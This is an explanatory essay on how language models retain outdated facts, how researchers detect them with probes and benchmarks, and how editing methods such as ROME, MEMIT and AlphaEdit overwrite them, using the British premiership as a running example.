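# Removing outdated knowledge from language models, and carrying the rest over to new languages, tasks and domains

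## What it means for a model to hold an outdated fact

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, collected up to some date, by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts that text well. In the process, the weights come to encode many facts, such as capitals, office-holders, drug doses and the names of software functions. The weights then stay fixed, even as some of these facts change. An outdated fact is an answer that used to be correct and that the model still gives.

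Two lines of research bear on the problem. Knowledge editing changes a trained model so that it gives a chosen new answer in place of an old one. Unlearning makes the model stop giving an answer, ideally as if it had never learned it, without specifying a replacement. Much of the early work on unlearning was a response to privacy law, in particular the European right to have personal data erased. Researchers later applied unlearning to copyrighted and dangerous material, and more recently to outdated facts, for which it is not always suitable.

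### A fact with dates attached

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Keir Starmer). A triple alone has no dates, so it needs a period of validity before it can be called outdated. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) pairs each subject and relation with the full list of holders, each with a start and an end date. Each interval excludes its end date, so on the day of a handover only the successor counts as the holder.

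The British premiership will serve as the running example. The Prime Minister's Office's *Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister* (2026) and its *Andy Burnham's first speech as Prime Minister* (2026) both carry the date 20 July 2026, and Burnham still held the office on 30 October, when he gave the *PM remarks at the National Economic Council* (2026). The record therefore reads:

- Keir Starmer, from 5 July 2024 up to 20 July 2026
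- Andy Burnham, from 20 July 2026, with no end date yet

Whether a model could have learned of the change depends on its knowledge cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model that the company released on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026. Both cutoffs fall before the handover, so neither model could have learned of it in training. Under Elbadry and colleagues' rule, the fact has "drifted" for both models because the recorded holder at the cutoff differs from the recorded holder now. The rule is based only on the record, not on what a given model learned.

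A training cutoff is a less precise boundary than it seems. News often covers a change before it happens. Burnham spent weeks as leader-in-waiting before he took office, according to Scripps News' *Andy Burnham officially takes over as Britain's prime minister* (2026), so a model whose training text ends in those weeks might name him as the likely successor and still give Starmer as prime minister, which is correct according to that text. A model with a cutoff well after July 2026 can also answer "Starmer". This second case is more interesting because the new answer may well be somewhere in the model's weights.

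### Answers as probabilities

When asked who the prime minister is, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) rather than looking up "Starmer" in a slot marked "prime minister". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. Both the old and the new answer therefore always have some probability, and the user usually sees the more probable one.

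Multiplying many small probabilities is awkward, so researchers add the natural logarithms of the token probabilities instead. This sum is the log-likelihood, and it is closer to zero when the text is more probable. It is measured in nats, and a gap of one nat means that one answer is about 2.72 times as probable as the other. If a model gives "Keir Starmer" a probability of 0.60 and "Andy Burnham" 0.03, the ratio is 20 and the gap is about 3 nats. Sums favor shorter names, so many studies compare the average per token.

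The KL divergence from one model to another is the average, over text drawn from the first model, of the first model's log-probability minus the second's, measured in nats. It is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every text. Researchers who edit models or make them unlearn facts often use it to check, or to enforce, that the changed model still behaves like the original on everything they meant to leave alone.

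### Fine-tuning, LoRA and why the old answer stays

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, normally on much less text than the original run used. As in the original run, the training algorithm measures the probability the model assigns to a passage, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. When the further training uses large amounts of ordinary text rather than a specialised set, researchers call it continued pretraining.

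LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a variant that trains far fewer parameters. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a LoRA update of rank 16 trains only 131,072 parameters. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives the general motive for such schemes, which is that ordinary updates can shift the model's internal representations in ways that overwrite what it learned earlier, and a frozen backbone limits this. Freezing W is a drawback for outdated facts, because W still encodes Starmer and anyone who removes a separately stored BA recovers the old model exactly.

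The training objective does not require a model to stop naming Starmer as prime minister, however much text it sees about Prime Minister Burnham. Training on a sentence such as "Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on Tuesday" makes Burnham more probable after similar words, and since probabilities sum to one, Starmer becomes somewhat less probable there. How much less probable Starmer becomes after a bare question, with no date or recent context, depends on how the network generalises. The new text also does not contradict the old, because a 2025 article that calls Starmer prime minister was correct when it was written, and there are two years of such articles.

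In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish cases where a model lacks the newer answer from cases where it has that answer but scores the older one higher. They took 8,746 handovers of office from Wikidata, a public database, and compared the scores that four openly available models gave to the old and new holders, first for a plain question and then for one that opened with a date from the newer holder's term. To ensure that the model could produce the new name, they kept only handovers where the name had an average log-probability of at least −3 per token under the dated question, or roughly a 5% chance for each token. Among those, the old name scored higher on the plain question and lower on the dated one in 4.1% to 10.3% of cases, depending on the model. A one-line date prefix brought back the newer holder in 61% to 81% of these conflicts.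 Hossain and colleagues suspect that models favor older facts because those facts appeared more often in training, though they test this only indirectly.

Deployed models can look much worse. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the Vietnamese reform of 1 July 2025, which cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34 and changed thousands of addresses in one day. It found that at least 20 of the models had learned about the reform. When asked about an old address without a date, 14 of those named only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding just a date to the question raised that share to as much as 100%. Both studies found models that can produce the new answer but don't, although one measured written answers and the other probability scores, and the reform was recent while many of the Wikidata handovers were a decade old.

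Fresh web crawls also contain many old pages, so training on them does less to update a model than one might expect. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six models on web text collected strictly after each model's cutoff. Only about 30–40% of the addresses were new; the rest had already been crawled. Five of the six models also improved on questions about events before the cutoff, which Öncel and colleagues attribute to this repetition. Presumably the repetition also reinforces outdated facts.

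However, *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) follows lineages of models in which each generation starts from the weights of the last, and finds that fresh data do overwrite old values in place, even though such lineages keep both what is still true and what no longer is. Overwriting can also damage knowledge that should be kept. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) trained a model further on facts that had changed between 2001 and 2023, mixing in some historical answers to preserve them. For changing facts left out of that mixture, the model lost about 25% of the past-year answers it had originally got right. In the experiments of Öncel and colleagues, the model that gained most, OLMo2-7B, went from wrong to right on 25.3% of true-or-false questions about events after its cutoff, and from right to wrong on 13.1%. Some of those losses must be guesses that flipped, as happens with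 true-or-false questions. Even so, further training is imprecise. It can leave "Who is prime minister?" answered with Starmer while damaging the answer to "Who was prime minister in 2025?", which should be Starmer.

### Four responses

A developer can train a new model from scratch on newer text. Öncel and colleagues call the cost prohibitive, and it is certainly too high just to update one office-holder. Training on everything published up to last month also includes all the old coverage, so the new model may show the same preference for the old answer that Phan and Nguyen found.

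Retrieval looks up stored text at question time and places it in the prompt, without changing the weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares the two approaches. It trains 20 facts into a model one after another, then asks questions without showing the facts, so any effect must come from the weights. For comparison, it gives the original model the relevant fact along with the question. For a single handover, retrieval is the obvious first choice because it takes little effort and is easy to undo. Its weakness is that the store holds both old and new documents. When Phan and Nguyen put a passage from before the reform and one from after it into the same prompt, small models without prior knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time. Five models with that knowledge did so 0–5% of the time, but they also differed in size or provider,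 so prior knowledge may not be the whole reason. When the lookup fails, the model answers from its weights, which still make Starmer the more likely answer.

To *edit* a model, someone specifies a question and its new answer, such as "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" and "Andy Burnham", and an algorithm computes a small change to the weights that makes the model give that answer. Some methods also called editing keep the new answers in a separate store or in the prompt instead. Hossain and Kagal (2025) point out in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* that editing redirects a question to a new target but does not remove the old information. Leftover knowledge is information about the old answer that someone can still recover after the edit.

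In *unlearning*, the developer suppresses or removes the old answer, typically by training against it, without supplying a new one. This is an odd choice for a question about who is prime minister, since the country has one and the user wants the name. Unlearning makes more sense when the old answer is harmful in itself and a refusal is acceptable, as with a withdrawn dosage recommendation for a drug.

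### What would count as success

Unlearning starts from two sets of examples. The forget set contains the content to remove, which here means questions answered with "Keir Starmer is the prime minister" and sentences that state this as current. The retain set contains examples on which the model's behaviour should not change, such as those about Starmer's earlier career, the prime ministers before him and the capital of France.

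A deletion is successful if the unlearned model behaves like the retraining reference, a model trained in the same way but without the forget set. Hossain and Kagal could apply this standard because they used TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, for which a model trained on the other 90% of the data serves as the reference. They used one editing method to make the model answer "dummy" to every question in the forget set, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the edited model and the reference (p = 0.121). But the edit also badly damaged the rest of the model. A combined score for everything it should have kept was 0.153, compared with 0.614 for the reference.

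Starmer is a harder case than an invented author. Building his retraining reference would require removing two years of British political news, most of which is accurate history. A likely answer from the resulting model is Rishi Sunak, the prime minister before Starmer. It might output "I don't know" instead, but probably not "Burnham". So a deletion that is perfect by the usual standard can expose an even older fact.

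Editing has its own three measures. Reliability is whether the model gives the new answer to the edited question, generality is whether it also gives that answer when the question is rephrased, and locality is whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Each is normally a percentage over many test questions.

| Question after the edit | Wanted answer | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom? | Andy Burnham | Reliability |
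| Who heads the British government? | Andy Burnham | Generality |
| Who was the British prime minister in March 2025? | Keir Starmer | Locality |
| Which office did Starmer hold from 2008 to 2013? | Director of Public Prosecutions | Locality |
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | Locality |

A crude edit that ties "British prime minister" to "Burnham" in every context passes the first two rows and the last, but it makes the model answer the March 2025 question incorrectly.

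### Three meanings of transfer

After a developer changes a model, the next concern is how well the change and the rest of the model's knowledge carry over to new languages, tasks and domains. Researchers use "transfer" to mean several different things.

Transfer between languages means that editing a fact in one language also changes the model's answers in others. For example, someone might update the model in English on who leads the British government, and a user might then ask in French. The model may still give the old answer in French, even if it scores well for generality on English rephrasings.

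Transfer is the effect of earlier learning on learning a new task or domain. Earlier learning can help or hinder, and when it hinders, this is called negative transfer. A related property is plasticity, how readily a trained model learns something new, which varies a lot between models. In experiments by Öncel and colleagues, models that had already seen more training text per weight tended to show smaller gains on recent events. The rank correlation was −0.63, excluding one of the six models as an exception. The models also differed in architecture and data, so the heavier earlier training may not be the cause.

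Transfer through later training concerns whether an update lasts when the same model is trained further. After an update, developers usually fine-tune the model on example conversations, or on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. Öncel and colleagues found that newly acquired knowledge survived the conversation stage, but that preference training then removed part of the gain in Llama-3.1-8B and increased it in OLMo2-7B. Deleted knowledge can also return after a small amount of further training, which is called relearning. A model that has unlearned Starmer's premiership might start naming him again after training on a little news from 2025, even if its developers did not intend to restore that fact.

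## Finding the facts a model has out of date

Before anyone can edit or unlearn outdated facts, they need a list of them. The direct way to get one is to ask the model many questions and compare its answers with dated records. *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) did this for 24 models and 130 facts about political leaders, athletes' clubs and heads of organisations. For each fact, it retrieved all current and past values from Wikidata at the time of the test, with start and end dates, so the benchmark itself could not go out of date. An answer counted as correct if it matched the current value, outdated if it matched an earlier one, and irrelevant if it matched none. GPT-4's answers were 80% correct, 13% outdated and 7% irrelevant. Those of GPT-2, a model from 2019, were 26% correct, 42% outdated and 32% irrelevant.

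These figures overstate how up to date the models are, because Mousavi and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and scored the fact as correct if any of them produced the current name, although most models changed their answers from one wording to another. Someone maintaining a model would do better to list a fact as outdated if any wording produces the old name. This is easy to automate, since comparing two snapshots of Wikidata shows which facts have changed, and the model's answers show which of those need correcting.

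### Five kinds of answer

We need both the record and the model's knowledge cutoff to tell whether a wrong name is outdated or invented, and whether the model could have learned the right one. Elbadry and colleagues therefore sort answers into five states. Suppose Adams coached a fictional football club until 2020, Brandt coached it from 2020 to 2023, and Castro has coached it since. Dumas never coached it. In 2026, someone asks two models who the coach is.

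| Answer | Model with a 2024 cutoff (no change since) | Model with a 2022 cutoff (coach has changed since) |
|---|---|---|
| Castro | Stable-correct | Correct, but outside the five states |
| Brandt | Anachronism | Obsolete-current |
| Adams | Anachronism | Stale recall |
| Dumas | Wrong, but outside the five states | Confabulation |

For a model with a 2022 cutoff, "Brandt" was correct when training stopped, but "Adams" was already wrong. Both names were once true, so the weights probably hold an old association that someone could overwrite or delete. There is no sign of such an association for "Dumas". Deleting that name would achieve little, and the model might produce another invented name instead. The label doesn't prove that the model invented the name, though, because a name can also go unmatched if Wikidata has a gap or the matching software missed a spelling.

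Models can give more invented answers than outdated ones. When asked about facts that had changed since its cutoff, Llama-2, the oldest model in the study, named a former holder 355 times and someone not recorded as a holder 864 times. For Gemma-2-9B, the counts were 127 and 135.

The state of a fact, such as who is British prime minister, depends on the model's training cutoff. The answer "Starmer" is obsolete-current for a model with a June 2026 cutoff and an anachronism for one trained on text up to October. A user would call both answers outdated, but only the June model has a fact that "drifted" in Elbadry and colleagues' sense. The distinction matters because their detector looks for drift.

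### Reading drift from the hidden states

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the list has 4,096 entries. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether a simple formula applied to this list could separate facts that had changed since the cutoff from those that had not.

They wrote 3,511 queries about 1,342 facts, covering heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. Each query named a year between 2010 and 2026 in which one holder served throughout. They put the queries to six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, with cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024, and recorded the hidden state h at the first meaningful token of each answer. A linear probe then computes

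p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, with a penalty that pushes most entries of w towards zero. The language model itself stays as it was.

Elbadry and colleagues split the data by fact, using 80% of the facts for training and 20% for testing, so that the probe could not memorise that a particular club had changed its coach and then be tested on the same club. They also kept only queries about years after each model's cutoff year, because queries about changed facts mostly concern recent years, and a probe given all years could do well using only the date in the question.

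The measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen query about a changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen query about an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe reached 0.94 to 0.98 with all years included and 0.80 to 0.93 with only post-cutoff years, so part of the higher score came from the date.

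Methods that measure confidence or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56 on the same task. One of them, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, so a model that names the same former coach every time looks certain. Elbadry and colleagues also flagged the 20% of answers with the highest token entropy, a simpler measure of uncertainty, and missed 55% of the stale recalls on average.

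The contrast is partly an effect of using small models. Elbadry and colleagues report that the six models answered only 8% to 24% of the queries about *unchanged* facts correctly. An error detector will therefore flag answers about both changed and unchanged facts, and can hardly separate the two. It might do better with a large model that gets most unchanged facts right, but nobody has yet tested one in this way.

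### What the probe saves in checking

A system could use the probe to decide which answers to look up. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that could look up only 20% of answers and chose those with the highest scores.

| How the system picks answers to check | Share of stale facts found |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Probe trained on correctness | 29% |
| Uncertainty about the first token | 45% |
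| How often the fact changed in the past | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

The drift probe is clearly the best of these, but it leaves more than a third of the stale facts unchecked. The simulation also supplies the right answer for every checked query, so it measures only how well each method selects queries to check.

By design, the probe also ignores anachronisms. In all six models, it gave them negative scores on average, meaning "no drift", while stale recalls got positive ones. Elbadry and colleagues see this as a strength, because it shows that the probe does more than react to old names. But a developer maintaining a model would need another test, such as the dated prompts of Hossain and colleagues, to find anachronisms. In five of the six models, these outnumbered the two kinds of outdated answer on drifted facts, although the counts include questions about past years.

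Anyone with a dated record of a fact can consult it directly, so the probe is most useful for facts that no database tracks. The closest test of this took a probe trained on the original four relations and applied it to 14 others, such as honours and corporate structure, where it scored 0.785. The probe has not been tested on software functions or drug doses.

### How can a model signal a change it never saw?

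A model's training text can contain reasons to expect a change, as with Burnham's weeks as leader-in-waiting. One of Elbadry and colleagues' examples is Llama-2 naming Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was due to leave office in January 2023, four months after the cutoff they used for Llama-2. Text from before the cutoff would have included his departure date and the fact that he could not run for a third consecutive term.

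Before the probe, Zhang and Choi (2023) had trained systems to estimate how long a fact would remain true (*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*). A question-answering system could then discard volatile facts or look them up. They found that this helped models avoid reciting outdated information and made their confidence better match their accuracy.

It is natural to suspect that the drift probe does the same thing under another name and mainly picks out facts of a changeable kind. Elbadry and colleagues tested this with a baseline that never looks inside the model. If a fact changed ρ times a year before the cutoff τ, and the question concerns the time t, the baseline's score is

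s = 1 − exp(−ρ(t − τ))

A club that replaced its coach three times in the ten years before the cutoff has ρ = 0.3, so two years after the cutoff its score is 1 − exp(−0.6), or about 0.45. For the 92% of queries whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff, this baseline formula reached an AUROC of 0.709, better than every confidence-based method. The probe reached 0.905. It also beat the baseline within each of the four relations, so its advantage doesn't come only from learning that coaches change more often than owners. For facts with no earlier change, the baseline is no better than chance, but the probe still scored 0.777.

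Another test gave pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between their cutoffs. In every pair, the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score in at least 97.5% of cases. A fixed property of the question, such as the kind of office, can't explain this difference, but an expectation learned from the training text could. For example, the earlier model's training text may have described a coach in a fourth losing season, and the later model's a successor who had just signed. The comparison also relies on two separately trained probes, whose scores may not be on the same scale.

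Two further results fit this explanation. The probe did best on facts whose holders often appear near dates in Dolma, a large public training corpus (AUROC 0.945 for the top quarter), and worst on those whose holders rarely do (0.782 for the bottom quarter). When Elbadry and colleagues removed the words about time from the questions, AUROC fell only from 0.919 to 0.881, which suggests that most of the signal concerns the fact rather than the time elapsed. Models may not even encode a consistent present date to compare against. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested OLMo2 models on 18 recurring facts, each worded three ways, and found that the answers did not clearly indicate a single year.

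The probe's score seems to estimate how likely a fact is to have changed, based on more than the past rate of change. It should be least accurate for unexpected changes, such as a death in office, and testing it on only those changes would help show whether this interpretation is right.

### Where a model's knowledge really ends

All of these labels depend on the model's cutoff, and the date a developer publishes is only a rough guide to it. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date up to which a model's knowledge of a particular source runs. They estimated it by measuring the probability a model assigns to successive versions of the same documents, and found that it often differs drastically from the reported cutoff.

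The gap can be large in newer models too. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked many models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for dates when their scores dropped. The score for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's score dropped a little in February 2023 and then almost to zero in December 2024, close to its declared cutoff of January 2025. Models also refuse more questions about recent events, so some of these drops may reflect training to refuse rather than missing knowledge.

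A model's cutoff can also vary by subject. Pęzik and colleagues place the cutoff of Llama 3.3 at about October 2023, near the official December 2023. But *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the 70-billion-parameter version did no better than chance on US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions after mid-2021. This is probably because the web repeats a big news story thousands of times and last month's exchange rate far less. A developer updating a model should therefore measure the cutoff on the kind of fact being updated. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does this for finance with 200 new questions a month. It reports both the month when accuracy starts to fall and the month when it stops falling, which describes a gradual decline better than a single date.

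According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge may also extend a few months beyond its stated cutoff, and only the release date is a firm upper limit.

Asking a model what it knows does not reliably identify its outdated facts. In Qian and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the answers, and it was right on 61% of those it said it did not know. Guessing does not explain the gap, because the questions were multiple-choice with a chance level of about 27%. The drift probe can work with an approximate cutoff date. When the cutoff was known only to within a year either way, the probe's average score across 18 relations fell from 0.882 to 0.840.

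### Outdated medical answers

Medical guidance is a harder test than office-holders because the answers are longer, the changes are often partial, and a mistake can hurt someone. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models between July and October 2026 on 142 questions about current Australian clinical rules. Without access to the rules, the models answered between 51.5% and 92.7% of the questions correctly. All 28 got one recently changed vaccine recommendation wrong, and 25 gave the earlier Australian rule.

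The share of errors that were outdated answers is less certain. Ten models tested in July gave 571 wrong answers, and Epstein could classify 153 of them. Of those 153, 66% were superseded Australian rules, 22% were foreign rules and 12% were fabricated. Superseded rules therefore made up at least 18% of all the errors, and perhaps much more. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) collected 96 questions that models had got wrong, and outdated guidance accounted for 13.5% of them.

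Multiple-choice questions that include the old answer as an option can separate outdated knowledge from other errors. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built 721 questions from revised guidelines, each offering the current recommendation, the old one, two plausible but wrong ones and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the old one 15%, and the two wrong ones together only 3%, so its errors were mostly outdated knowledge rather than random mistakes. Several small models chose the old recommendation about a quarter of the time. Accuracy fell steadily for newer guidelines instead of dropping at the training cutoff, perhaps because newer guidelines had had less time to be repeated on the web.

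In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) asked eight models 512 medical questions on which the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, had changed its verdict. The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. These figures deserve caution, because random guessing among the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted, not enough information) would pick the outdated one a third of the time. Vladika and colleagues also often found references to old reviews in the models' explanations, which is better evidence that the models' knowledge was out of date.

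Giving a model the current text fixes many, but not all, of these errors. All 28 models Epstein tested got the vaccine question right when given the relevant clause. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models both the old recommendation and the new guideline's evidence, then asked for the updated recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the revision in 98.0% of cases but incorporated it fully in only 77.9%. Retained outdated advice probably accounts for only a small part of that gap. In the small model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, 41.5% of responses were incomplete, but only 5.9% kept outdated content.

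The reference answers need dates too. Epstein took the answer to a question about rheumatic fever from a 2017 review, although the Australian guideline had changed in 2020. Until Epstein corrected the answer in October 2026, the benchmark marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current rule and 8 right for giving the old one.

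## Overwriting a fact in the weights

A developer who has a list of outdated facts can try to overwrite them. Locate-and-edit methods use a formula to calculate a change to a few weight matrices, instead of training the model on new text. The best-known ones date from 2022 to 2024. They assume that part of each layer works like a lookup table, and that researchers can find the layers where a model looks up a given fact. Later tests cast doubt on the second assumption, although the edits often work anyway.

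### A layer as a store of keys and values

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer adds two things to a token's hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part works on that one token alone. Leaving out a rescaling step, the feed-forward output for a hidden state h is

m = W₂ f(W₁h)

where f is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry. W₁ turns h into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and W₂ turns that list back into one of the original length.

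*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that each entry of the longer list responds to some pattern in the text, and that the matching column of W₂ makes the words that tend to follow that pattern more likely. The editing methods use a coarser version of this idea, treating the whole list k = f(W₁h) as a key and the output W₂k as its value. For example, a key might represent "the United Kingdom", and its value what the model associates with that country, including its prime minister. Updating the prime minister means changing W₂ (W from here on) so that the same key produces a different value.

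### Causal tracing

To find out which layers matter, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
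3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third measures how much that hidden state contributes. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already knew, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 percentage points. Meng and colleagues then restored only the feed-forward outputs at that token, ten neighbouring layers at a time, and the effect peaked at 6.6 points. When they restored the attention outputs instead, it peaked at 1.6 points.

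"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that the feed-forward parts of a model's middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reads the last token of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the sentence. Sometimes an earlier token in the name is the decisive one, as with "Windows" in "Windows Media Player".

### ROME's rank-one update

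Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes W in one layer. It first computes a key k for the subject and a value v for the new answer. To get k, it runs the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random openings and averages the keys at the name's last token.

To get the value, it searches for a vector that, when substituted for the layer's output at "Kingdom", makes the model complete "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Andy Burnham". The search also penalises KL divergence from the original model's predictions after "The United Kingdom is a", so that the model still treats the United Kingdom as a country. The search does not change any weights.

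The remaining step is to find a new matrix W′ that gives v for k and disturbs the old pairs as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the old keys and those of V their values, and let C = KKᵀ. ROME assumes that W already fits the old pairs with the smallest possible squared error, which means that

WC = VKᵀ

The new matrix should minimise the same error subject to W′k = v. Solving this with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, gives

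W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by C⁻¹ leaves

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Substituting this into W′k = v then gives

Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The numerator is the gap between the wanted output and the current one, and the denominator is a single number. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text because the old keys cannot be read directly from a model. The overall scale of C cancels out of the formula, so an average over sample keys is enough.

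The change is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. This pattern is easy to notice, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use it to identify which layer someone has edited.

### Where side effects come from

The formula also gives the effect on any other key q. Its output moves by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

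so the more a key overlaps with the edited one, the further its output moves. A two-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, the key (0.6, 0.8) and the target value (1, 0). The current output is (0.6, 0.8), so the gap is (0.4, −0.8). The denominator is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the change to W is

[[0.24, 0.32], [−0.48, −0.64]]

| Key | Output before | Output after |
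|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the edited key | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to it | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (1, 0), overlapping with it | (1, 0) | (1.24, −0.48) |

The third key has an overlap of 0.6 with the edited key, so the edit unintentionally moves its output by 60% of the gap, or (0.24, −0.48). In a real model, the third key might belong to another country that the model represents similarly.

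C determines how large these side effects are for each key. Suppose keys like (1, 0) are common, so that C is [[4, 0], [0, 1]]. The output for (1, 0) then moves by only about (0.08, −0.16), but the output for (0, 1) moves by (0.44, −0.88) instead of (0.32, −0.64). ROME therefore changes the outputs for common keys less and the outputs for rare keys more.

The same reasoning suggests that the edit may cause wrong answers to questions about the past. A transformer of this kind processes text from left to right, so in "Who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in March 2025?" the key at "Kingdom" can't depend on the date that follows. It will be close to the edited key, and the layer will supply the value for Burnham. Later layers have access to the date, but the search for v did nothing to make them use it.

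ROME edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Updating who leads Britain and updating what Burnham's job is presumably need separate edits too.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts they built to see whether an edit could override what a model had learned. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on all the edited prompts and 96.4% of rephrasings. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. These scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model can pass and still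 generate a third.

### Many facts at once: MEMIT

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to batches with a method called MEMIT. Let the columns of N be the new keys and those of M their wanted values. MEMIT minimises the errors on old and new pairs together:

‖W′K − V‖² + ‖W′N − M‖²

The minimum satisfies W′(C + NNᵀ) = VKᵀ + MNᵀ. Writing W′ as W + Δ, and subtracting WC = VKᵀ as before, gives

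Δ = RNᵀ(C + NNᵀ)⁻¹

where R = M − WN holds the gap for each new fact. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main difference between the two methods: ROME requires the new pair to hold exactly, while MEMIT treats it as one more term in the total error. In the two-dimensional example, with C as the identity, MEMIT makes half of ROME's change and the edited key's output stops halfway, at (0.8, 0.4). The scale of C now matters, and a setting λ determines how much weight the old keys get.

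MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It first finds the target hidden state at layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to make up a sixth of the difference between the current and target states, recomputes what remains, edits layer 4 to make up a fifth of that, and so on until layer 8 makes up the rest. After a single batch of 10,000 edits, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, compared with 21.0% after 10,000 successive ROME edits.

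### Protecting chosen keys: AlphaEdit

MEMIT trades errors on old facts against errors on new ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes this trade-off by allowing only changes that have no effect on a chosen set of old keys. These keys come from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and form the columns of the matrix K.

They then split C = KKᵀ into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the protected keys use it. If U contains only the directions with an eigenvalue of zero, the projection matrix P = UUᵀ removes everything the protected keys use, so PK = 0. Any change of the form ΔP therefore leaves their outputs alone:

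(W + ΔP)K = WK

AlphaEdit only has to fit the new facts, with a penalty on the size of the change and another on disturbing earlier edits. If the columns of E are the keys of those earlier edits and I is the identity matrix, the change it adds to W is

RNᵀP(EEᵀP + NNᵀP + I)⁻¹

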